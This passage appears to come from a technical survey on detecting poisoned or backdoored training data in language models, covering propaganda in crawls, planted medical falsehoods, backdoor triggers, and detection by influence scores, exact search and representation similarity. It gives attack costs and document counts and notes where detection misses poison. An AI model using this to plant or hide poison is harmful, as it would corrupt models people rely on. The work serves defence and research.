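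The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported the claims of a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Both studies describe chatbots that search the web, so neither shows that any of this material is in a pretraining corpus. A developer can keep the sites out of a chatbot's search results by blocking them.

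### From publication to learning

To show that a campaign has poisoned a model, an investigator needs evidence that a crawler collected the text, that the text survived filtering, and that the model learned something from it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is one of the few attempts to trace real propaganda all the way to a model. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for material from several campaigns. It then gave the opening sentence of a known text to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no fine-tuning, to see whether the model would recite the rest.

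| Text | In Common Crawl | Recitation test |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | impossible, since most of the text is newer than the model |
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT, January 2023 | at least 17 copies in 2023 | almost word for word |
| Main site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | no recitation |
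| Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | pages with no article text | no recitation |
| Press release on Glassbridge sites from a Chinese state broadcaster | full text | almost word for word |

Scripts load Glassbridge's articles and the adverts after the page opens, so neither reached the corpus. Nobody designed this as a defence, and the press releases on the same sites reached it because they don't depend on scripts.

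The RT result is good evidence that Llama trained on some copy of the article. It doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers about its subject, which would require a comparison with a model trained without the article. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret because a page in Common Crawl may never reach training, as DFRLab points out, and a model can train on a page without memorising it word for word.

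There is evidence that Pravda's pages reached the crawl, but not that they affected a model. DFRLab expects the 40,000 pages to skew future models but could not test this. Because the network mostly copies existing text, deduplication may remove many of them. Although 40,000 is far above 250, that threshold applies to documents that all teach one narrow behaviour, whereas Pravda's pages are assorted news articles.

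The strongest evidence that published text has changed models comes from Chinese state news, which probably wasn't published as an attack. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open pretraining corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. When they gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of this news, the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases.

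Waight and colleagues then tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news pushed the model in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional.

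Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a blocklist of official sites would have missed most of the text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from known state-media sites and found that they made up 0.19% of the English text crawled in 2025 and 17.8% of all the Uyghur text. Such a search also misses copies on other sites, so if other countries' state media spreads the way China's does, the true shares are considerably higher.

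All of those pages had passed FineWeb's ordinary filters. State media is usually well written and looks informative, so a quality filter is unlikely to reject it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes adding a separate step for Russian propaganda. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters started blocking crawlers. This also helps attackers, because when a reliable site leaves the corpus, false text makes up a larger share of what remains on that site's subjects.

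### Planted medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, showed that models learn from planted falsehoods, but not that an attacker could get such text into a training corpus. The researchers generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and inserted some of them directly into The Pile, a widely used open training dataset.

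In the smallest attack, 2,000 articles about vaccines replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. The articles cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%, according to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Ordinary testing may not reveal the damage. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

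The researchers also estimated what the attack would take against Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes their answer as 40,000 articles for under $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training data, so the estimate assumes that the poison rate has to stay the same. On that assumption, the example corpus would need

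2,000 × 15 trillion / 100 billion = 300,000 articles

at a cost of about $750. If the number of documents is what matters, as in the backdoor experiments, 2,000 might still be enough. Writing the articles is cheap either way, and the attacker's real difficulty is getting them crawled and past the filters.

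## The case for tracing poison by influence

An attacker can change almost anything about a poisoned document, including its subject, style and language. But for the attack to work, training on the document must still move the model's parameters towards the planted behaviour. A score that measures this movement should therefore pick out poisoned documents even when their wording looks ordinary.

That is the argument for training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples are responsible for a given output. It starts from an output, so it can only begin once somebody has seen the backdoor work. For the backdoor that makes a model answer in German, the query is a prompt containing the code phrase, paired with the German answer. The developer wants to know which of the 15 billion documents in the example corpus made that answer likely.

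The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, retrain the model, and measure the change in loss on the query. Doing this for every document would take 15 billion training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the same change from a single trained model.

### Deriving the influence score

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in its standard form, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Write L(z) for the loss on a training document z, L(q) for the loss on the query, and ∇ for a gradient. Assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n documents, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

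average loss + ε × L(z)

The best parameters shift by a small amount Δ. At the new parameters, the gradient of the average loss is no longer zero but roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. The whole expression is at its minimum, so its gradient must be zero:

HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0

Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z)

To get the effect on the query, take the dot product of this shift with the query gradient (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

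change in L(q) ≈ −ε × ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Each document starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. Removal therefore raises the loss on the query by 1/n times

influence score = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that the document made the query's output more likely.

The last factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. The query gradient gives the directions that affect the output under investigation. If the two don't overlap, the score is zero, even if the document strongly affected the model in other ways.

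The inverse Hessian adjusts a document's estimated influence for the effect of the rest of the corpus. One more document hardly moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because many other documents constrain them there, but it can move them a long way in flat directions. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse Hessian therefore shrinks its components in steep directions and enlarges those in flat ones. This should help with backdoors, because almost no clean document contains the trigger, so clean text does little to constrain what the model does after it.

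### A model with two parameters

Imagine a model with only two parameters. The first affects German text in general, and the second affects mainly what follows the code phrase. The query gradient is (2, 1). The Hessian has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.25 and 4. For a poisoned document with the gradient (2, 2), the plain dot product and the influence score are

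2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6

2 × 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 4 × 2 = 9

Compare it with an ordinary German page and a very long German page:

| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | Influence score | Score after unit normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | (2, 2) | 6 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary German page | (6, 0) | 12 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Very long German page | (20, 2) | 42 | 18 | 0.75 |

The plain dot product ranks the poisoned document last. The inverse Hessian moves it above the ordinary page, but the long page still ranks first because its gradient is so large.

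Unit normalisation removes this advantage by comparing only the directions of the gradients. It first multiplies each gradient by the square root of the inverse Hessian, here 0.5 and 2, which turns the query into (1, 2) and the poisoned document into (1, 4). It then divides their dot product by both lengths:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 4) / (√5 × √17) ≈ 0.98

The poisoned document now ranks first. However, the result measures how specifically the document pushes the model towards the query's output, and no longer estimates what would happen if the document were absent. For a suspected document, this specificity is arguably more useful to know.

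### Making the formula computable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact part has about 281 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 34 million in total.

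The "E" in EK-FAC refers to a correction. After finding the main directions of curvature from the small matrices, the method makes another pass over the training data to measure the curvature along each one more accurately. Sindlinger and colleagues tried the correction and saw no clear benefit from it, so they used the simpler K-FAC.

The gradients are also too big to store, since each document's gradient has one entry per parameter. Random projection multiplies a gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, while keeping dot products between gradients close to their original values. The developer can compute this list once for each document and reuse it for every later query. *TrackStar*, a method from Google DeepMind, uses lists of 65,536 numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes compressing gradients further, to 64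 numbers per layer.

The formula also relies on assumptions that don't hold for large models. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a true minimum, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Developers can fix this by adding a small number to each of the Hessian's diagonal entries, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such fixes change what the score estimates.

The formula estimates the effect of removing one document, but a backdoor comes from a group of documents. Removing one of the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would probably leave the backdoor almost intact, so each one would have a very small effect on its own. The ranking can still be right if clean documents have even smaller effects on the same query.

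Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured how much accuracy the approximations lose. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, 400 times on different parts of a dataset and compared the real changes in loss with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of the training run. Influence is therefore predictable in principle, but MAGIC has to run alongside training from the start and save the intermediate states, which nobody has done for a large pretraining run. The low correlations may also understate how well EK-FAC and TrackStar can trace poison, because the test used ordinary text, with no planted group of documents all pushing the model towards one behaviour.

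### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

The largest test on pretraining data is still an early one, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage against each of 5,415 factual queries. Each query was a prompt, such as one asking which country a certain college is in, followed by the correct answer. Earlier studies had searched only a small sample of the corpus for fewer than 100 outputs.

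TrackStar combines the techniques above with two others. Like some earlier methods, it divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, which the training software already stores, before projection so that a few unusually active parameters don't dominate. It also introduces a new step, mixing the gradients of the queries into its approximation of the Hessian. This reduces the weight of anything the queries share, such as the fixed wording of the question, which otherwise attracts irrelevant passages.

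In a backdoor investigation, mixing in the query gradients could do harm, because the queries would all share the trigger and the planted behaviour that the investigator wants to trace. Estimating the shared part from prompts without the trigger would be a sensible precaution.

The researchers judged the results in two ways. First, they used another language model to check whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. They checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found about 12% were wrong. Second, in the tail-patch test, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this rise over the top ten passages for every query.

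| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (similarity search) | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without the Hessian | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without the Hessian or unit normalisation | 1.5% | 0.04 |

BM25, which ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But the passages TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

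These figures support the central claim of the influence view, that the text which changes a model most can differ from the text most similar to its output. One query was about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. That makes Dutch a likely answer, but the passage never mentioned his language, so a keyword search for the language would have missed it.

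The tail-patch test somewhat favours influence scores, because a training step on a passage changes the query's loss by roughly the dot product of the passage's and query's gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a refined version of that dot product. Even with this advantage, the version without the Hessian and normalisation did worse than word matching. More importantly, the test measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, not how much it learned from that passage during pretraining. Once a backdoor is in place, the model may have little left to learn from a poisoned document.

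TrackStar's mistakes would also cause trouble for an investigator. When the model correctly answered that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage was an unrelated podcast announcement. Long or repetitive pages also sometimes scored highly, because many weakly relevant sentences can add up to a high score. Results were better for facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in C4, a range that includes the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments. For those facts, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40% partly matched one of the names in it.

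TrackStar also found more supporting passages as models grew and trained on more text. If that trend continues, influence scores should be easier to interpret on current models than on the 8-billion-parameter one. On that model, the method's accuracy was still rising with longer stored gradients when memory ran out, so some of its errors come from compressing the gradients.

### Later tests of influence in pretraining

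No larger test on a full pretraining corpus appears to have followed. Later work has used bigger models but much less data. *LoRIF* (2026) traced outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model, but to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, also with fine-tuning data. *STRIDE* (2026) covers pretraining, but on runs of up to 18.2 billion tokens, about a ninth the size of C4.

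The smaller experiments have better controls. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a certain grammatical feature. They kept only the test cases that the second model got wrong, so they could be fairly sure which sentences had taught the feature. They trained their largest models on 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of 5 million sentences.

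Training sentences were ranked by their score for a correct test sentence minus their score for an almost identical incorrect one. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the feature being tested. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, compared with 100% for BM25. For facts, it was 35% or less. Many of the results without the feature were still relevant. For instance, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

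This subtraction could be very useful for tracing a backdoor. A query with a German answer will give high scores to ordinary German pages, because the model learned German from them. The investigator can also score the same answer after the same prompt without the code phrase, and subtract the second score from the first. German pages should contribute to both scores, while poisoned documents should contribute mainly to the first. In the two-parameter example, if the query without the code phrase has the gradient (2, 0), the scores after normalisation and subtraction are 0.73 for the poisoned document, −0.55 for the ordinary page and −0.18 for the long page, so only the poisoned document's score remains positive.

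Subtraction has already helped with a related problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a small model pretrained on 1 billion tokens. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, because common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had scored highly alongside toxic passages. When the team subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and suppressed only the highest-scoring clusters of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Toxic language is spread across the web, so this task differs from finding 250 documents, but the experiment shows that scoring tokens can reveal a cause that is missed when whole documents are scored.

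Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, explain why this happens. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found only 45% of them. The useful evidence was in a few tokens, and the usual practice of averaging over the whole document diluted it.

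The ordinary loss makes matters worse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Yu and colleagues compare the gradient of the ordinary loss with that of the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)):

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If a model has learned a token so well that p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only 1% as large as the other. A successful backdoor could therefore go undetected, because the model predicts the planted words confidently and they add little to the document's score.

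Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, and one document moved from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. Such a change could determine whether an investigator finds a planted comment that makes up only 5% of a page. The investigator would still have to decide how many tokens to keep without knowing how long the planted text is.

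Changing the loss also helped when the team removed the highest-scoring documents from a different, existing dataset and retrained. At the largest removal, factual accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8% for one method, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC with both changes. A larger fall means the scores had identified more of the text the answers depended on.

### Planted poison in fine-tuning sets

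The most direct evidence on poison comes from fine-tuning. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned 250 of 5,000 instruction examples into backdoor examples. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture, and the trigger worked on more than 99% of test prompts. For each bad output, they ranked the 5,000 examples with six established gradient methods and one of their own, RepT.

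RepT uses the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token. It takes the representation of the prompt's last token from a middle or final layer, which describes the prompt, and joins it to the gradient at the answer's first token, which describes how the representation would have to change to produce that answer. It then compares each training example with the bad output by measuring the angle between their joined lists. It uses neither a Hessian nor the gradients of the parameters.

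The researchers repeated the test with harmful answers and with false statements about silver and Canada. The table gives the precision among the top 250 or 100 results. Because each cut-off equals the number of planted examples, precision and recall are equal.

| Planted examples | Size of set | RepT | Six parameter-gradient methods | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 backdoor examples | 5,000 | over 99% | 4% to 8% | 5% |
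| 250 harmful answers | 5,000 | 97% to 99% | 3% to 29% | 5% |
| 100 false facts | 1,000 | 88% to 98% | 11% to 53% | 10% |

Parameter gradients failed on the backdoor even in this tiny set, with results close to random choice. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples, and also found that gradient size depends heavily on answer length. They didn't test TrackStar, EK-FAC or the changes that Yu and colleagues later proposed, so the result may understate how well current influence methods work. But it does count against the simple version of the argument, because the poison had changed the models and most scores based on parameter gradients still could not find it.

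RepT's success supports a broader version of the argument, in which the evidence is inside the model even if the parameters are a poor place to look for it. But RepT partly measures resemblance, since the backdoor examples all share a trigger and a type of answer. A similarity search using the model's own representations might do nearly as well, and in the harmful-answer test each half of the RepT signature was informative by itself.

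*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* addresses the problem of irrelevant words in a similar setting. An unsafe text contains a few tokens that make it unsafe and many neutral ones that add noise to its representation. The method reduces the effect of the neutral tokens in both the training examples and the known unsafe texts before comparing them. This improved the detection of gender bias and the filtering of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Both tasks start from a small set of known bad examples and involve no hidden trigger.

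Finding suspicious examples is only useful if removing them changes the model, and a few studies have tested this. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes an experiment that removed 30 examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. In one of its settings, choosing the 30 by attribution made the model safer than choosing them with a classifier for harmful text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, examines a fault that nobody had planted, in which an open model complied with some harmful requests after preference training that it had refused before. Goodfire traced the fault to particular training examples using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representations. Filtering out those examples and retraining greatly reduced the fault.

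All of these sets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus, and their examples are divided into a prompt and an answer. RepT relies on the boundary between the two, which web pages don't have, so an investigator would have to choose which tokens to compare without knowing where on the page the poison is. Poison also made up 5% or 10% of the examples, compared with one document in 60 million in the example corpus. A set with 4,750 clean examples is too small to show whether a method wrongly flags one clean document in every 10,000.

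Timing is another problem. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers examined each model right after it learned the backdoor. A pretraining backdoor may only be discovered in a finished assistant, after several more stages of training, and the investigator then has to choose which version of the model to use for the gradients. The finished model shows the bad behaviour clearly, but later training may have changed how it responds to raw web text. The version from the end of pretraining is closer to the documents, but the backdoor may be much weaker there, as it was in Hu and colleagues' agents before fine-tuning, so a query built on that version may have very little bad behaviour to trace.

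## The case for text search and similarity search

An investigator who already knows the trigger may be able to find the poisoned documents with a text search, without using gradients. For example, to teach a model to answer in German after a code phrase, an attacker has to train it on documents that contain the phrase, and the phrase should appear almost nowhere else in the corpus.

Searching the text has practical advantages over influence scores. It doesn't use the model, so there is no need to choose which version to take gradients from, and one index works for every model trained on the corpus. A person can also check a result by reading it. In the TrackStar experiment, word matching found passages that stated a fact far more often than influence scores did, and other comparisons on facts gave similar results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and others in which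 BM25 beat both a gradient method and similarity search. They also cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 influence results in only 30% to 55% of cases.

An investigator can sometimes search for the planted output instead of the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained their agents to run one fixed command, and an investigator could search for that command word for word. But the trigger is usually the better query, because a search for gibberish output would find nothing, and a search for output in German would return millions of harmless German pages. An investigator who has seen the bad behaviour but doesn't know what triggered it would first have to recover the trigger from the model.

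### Ranking documents by shared words

BM25 gives each document a score for every query word it contains and adds the scores up. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) sets out the version in Lucene, an open-source search library. For one query word, the score is

score = IDF × f / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length) + f)

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

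Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n is the number of those documents that contain the word. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is large for rare words and close to zero for words that appear in almost every document. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. Yu and colleagues set them to 1.5 and 0.75, which are typical values.

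Suppose the trigger is an invented word that appears once in each of the 250 poisoned documents in the example corpus and nowhere else. The investigator searches for that word together with "German" and "the". For pages of average length, the denominator is simply 1.5 + f:

| Query word | Documents containing it | IDF | Times on the page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 250 | 17.9 | 1 | 7.2 |
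| "German" | 150 million | 4.6 | 10 | 4.0 |
| "the" | 7.5 billion | 0.69 | 20 | 0.6 |

The document counts for the two real words are only for illustration. The fraction in the formula never exceeds 1, so a word can't score more than its IDF, and even a page full of the word "German" stays below 4.6. A single appearance of the invented word therefore outweighs any number of repetitions of the other two.

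Long poisoned pages can score too low. If the invented word appears once in a comment under a 5,000-token article, the denominator rises to 7 and the score falls to 2.6, below that of an ordinary page about German. Searching for the invented word alone avoids this, because pages without it then score zero and all 250 poisoned documents rank first.

BM25 also ignores word order. If the trigger is a phrase made of common words, each word has a low IDF, and pages that use the same words in other sentences score as highly as the poisoned ones. The investigator needs an exact search to find the phrase.

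### Finding an exact string with a suffix array

The simplest exact search reads the whole corpus from beginning to end. A suffix array avoids this by doing the sorting in advance. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so the sentence "the cat saw the dog" has five suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| cat saw the dog | 2 |
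| dog | 5 |
| saw the dog | 3 |
| the cat saw the dog | 1 |
| the dog | 4 |

The suffix array is the list of positions 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other, so both occurrences of "the" are at the end. To look up a string, a program compares it with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With 15 trillion suffixes, this takes about 44 comparisons. The result is a block of neighbouring entries, and its length is the exact number of times the string occurs in the corpus.

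The Allen Institute for AI has built a public tool on this idea. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool links answers from the institute's OLMo models to their complete training data. For the largest model, that data, including the fine-tuning data, has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool processes each answer in five steps.

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. One lookup for each starting position is enough. If the corpus doesn't contain the full string, the lookup ends at the place where the string would have been, and one of the two neighbouring suffixes shares the longest possible opening with it.
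2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the lowest results, about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
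5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. They ran on an ordinary server without specialised AI processors, though the index needed 40 terabytes of fast disk storage. A language model rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation.

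As it stands, the tool would be a poor way to investigate a backdoor. It looks for matches to the answer, while the trigger is in the prompt, which affects only the final ranking. If the investigator did enter the trigger as the text to match, the tool would retrieve at most 10 of the 250 poisoned documents, a recall of 4%. Neither limit comes from the suffix array itself, which holds the position of every match. On the hardware that Liu and colleagues describe, one lookup takes about 960 disk reads, and the disks manage 80,000 reads a second. The example corpus would need an index in about 30 parts instead of their 12, so finding a known trigger in it would take

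960 × 30 / 12 = 2,400 reads

2,400 / 80,000 = 0.03 seconds

Opening all 250 documents would take a little longer. If the trigger is a fixed, rare string, recall should then be close to 100%.

Searching for the string is less precise when harmless documents also contain it. Once an attack becomes public, for example, news articles and forum posts will quote the trigger, and later crawls will include them. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as a cause of the model's answer. There is strong reason to suspect a document that contains the trigger, but to show that a set of documents caused the backdoor, a developer would have to train a model without them.

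### From one poisoned document to the rest

If an investigator finds one poisoned document, perhaps through a tip or by chance, exact search can help find the others even when the trigger is unknown. A document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the 250-document experiments, has 1,680 starting positions, and a program can count how often the short phrases starting at each one occur in the corpus. Most will be either unique to that document or common throughout the corpus. A phrase that occurs in a few hundred otherwise unrelated documents is worth investigating, although menus, licence notices and popular quotations will produce the same pattern. If the phrase is the trigger, one more search finds every document that contains it.

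A document's source is another lead. OLMoTrace gives the original address for most of the web pages it displays, so an investigator can look up everything else from the same site. The records for program code are better. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) note that each file in The Stack v2, an open collection of code for training models, has a permanent identifier that links to its repository, history of changes and authors. If one file is poisoned, the investigator can check everything else its author contributed.

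Source records help less when the attacker has posted on other people's sites, because two poisoned comments may be on different domains and the rest of each page is harmless. Shared wording is more useful in these cases. Waight and colleagues used it to find copies of Chinese state news, most of which were outside the known government and news sites.

Dates can narrow the search. FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots of the web. If the example corpus were divided evenly in the same way, each snapshot would hold about 156 million documents. If the attacker posted everything within a few weeks and all 250 poisoned documents are in one snapshot, they make up one in 625,000 documents there, compared with one in 60 million in the whole corpus. One snapshot is still far too large to read, but searching it alone for any other clue would return about a hundredth as many false matches as searching the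 whole corpus.

There is some evidence that poisoned documents resemble one another, but it comes from a different kind of attack. *GuardRAG* (2026) studies attackers who plant documents for chatbots to look up while answering. Across 900 test queries, the poisoned documents were on average closer to each other than to the clean ones in 896 cases, and in 862 cases a clustering program put all the poisoned documents it was given into one group. The poisoned documents for each query were written to target the same question, so they were almost guaranteed to be similar. A pretraining attacker can put the trigger in pages on many subjects, which might then have little else in common.

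### Similarity search inside the model

Similarity search can find documents related to a query even if they don't share its exact words. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and looks for documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is also the measure for comparing gradients after unit normalisation.

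The vectors can come from a separate model built for search or from the model under investigation. The second option, often called representation similarity, is attractive for finding backdoors because a backdoored model has learned to respond to the trigger. Its internal state after a triggered prompt should therefore resemble its state after a poisoned example and differ from its state after an ordinary prompt.

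*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models learned to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger and to refuse the same requests without it. For each triggered test prompt, the researchers ranked the training examples with three influence methods and with representation similarity, which compared the model's final-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt and of each example.

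The table gives two results for each approach. The first is how often the top-ranked example had the same trigger as the test prompt. The second is the share of top results that had that trigger, with the cutoff set at the number of training examples containing it. For a trigger that appeared in 300 examples, the cutoff is the top 300 results, so the share is both the recall and the precision.

| Number of triggers | Influence, top result | Influence, recall | Similarity, top result | Similarity, recall |
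|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72% to 82% | 73% to 79% | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| Three | 31% to 52% | 21% to 35% | 100% | 95% to 99% |
| Five | 16% to 43% | 18% to 27% | 96% to 100% | 89% to 91% |

The influence results are even weaker than they look. The paper describes categories of equal size, with about 300 training examples each. If the untriggered refusals formed one more category of that size, random guessing would be right half the time with one trigger and a sixth of the time with five. Some of the influence methods would then have done little better than chance with five triggers.

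Li and colleagues think the idea of influence is itself part of the problem, because a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on harmless examples and another on harmful ones. Both copies were the same distance from the original parameters, but the first complied with fewer than 1% of harmful test requests and the second with 91%. This result supports their view less than it seems to, since an influence score depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, and the two copies had clearly moved in different directions. Approximation errors, which the researchers also blame, may explain more of the failure.

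Representation similarity also works less generally than the table suggests. The triggers came at the end of the prompts, next to where the researchers took the vectors, and the test prompts had the same form as the training examples. In a later benchmark by Yu and colleagues, where the queries were worded differently from the documents, representation similarity had an average recall of 10%, 0% and 14% on three tasks, compared with 96% to 100% for BM25. The vector at the last token of a web page may contain little information about a phrase in the middle, so a similarity search for poison would probably have to divide pages into short pieces. At 100 tokens per piece, the example corpus would have 150 billion pieces.

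In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that representation similarity misses more harmful examples as they become rarer. They mixed 20 harmful examples, this time without triggers, into different numbers of harmless ones. When half the examples were harmful, the method found about 98% of the harmful ones. When only 8% were harmful, the top result was still right at least 96% of the time, but the method found only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. Poison in the example corpus is about 5 million times rarer than the harmful examples in that last test.

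Results may also vary between training runs. In one test from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), which covers backdoors and other planted faults, representation similarity had an average precision of 0.26, with a spread of 0.24 between runs. Random ranking scored 0.11. A developer usually has only one finished model to examine, so can't average over several.

Search and influence also tend to retrieve different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the five nearest training examples each method retrieves for the same query. On a fact-tracing dataset, BM25 and a gradient method shared only one of the five even where they agreed most, while the gradient method and representation similarity shared three. An investigator with enough time therefore has reason to try more than one method.

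### When the words don't match

Exact search fails if the text has changed even slightly. Gurioli and colleagues measured this on a collection of 100,000 code files. They took fragments of code, replaced some of the repeated names in each with random strings, as a programmer or a model might when adapting code, and searched for the file each fragment came from. Each replacement breaks a long match into shorter ones, which also appear in many unrelated files.

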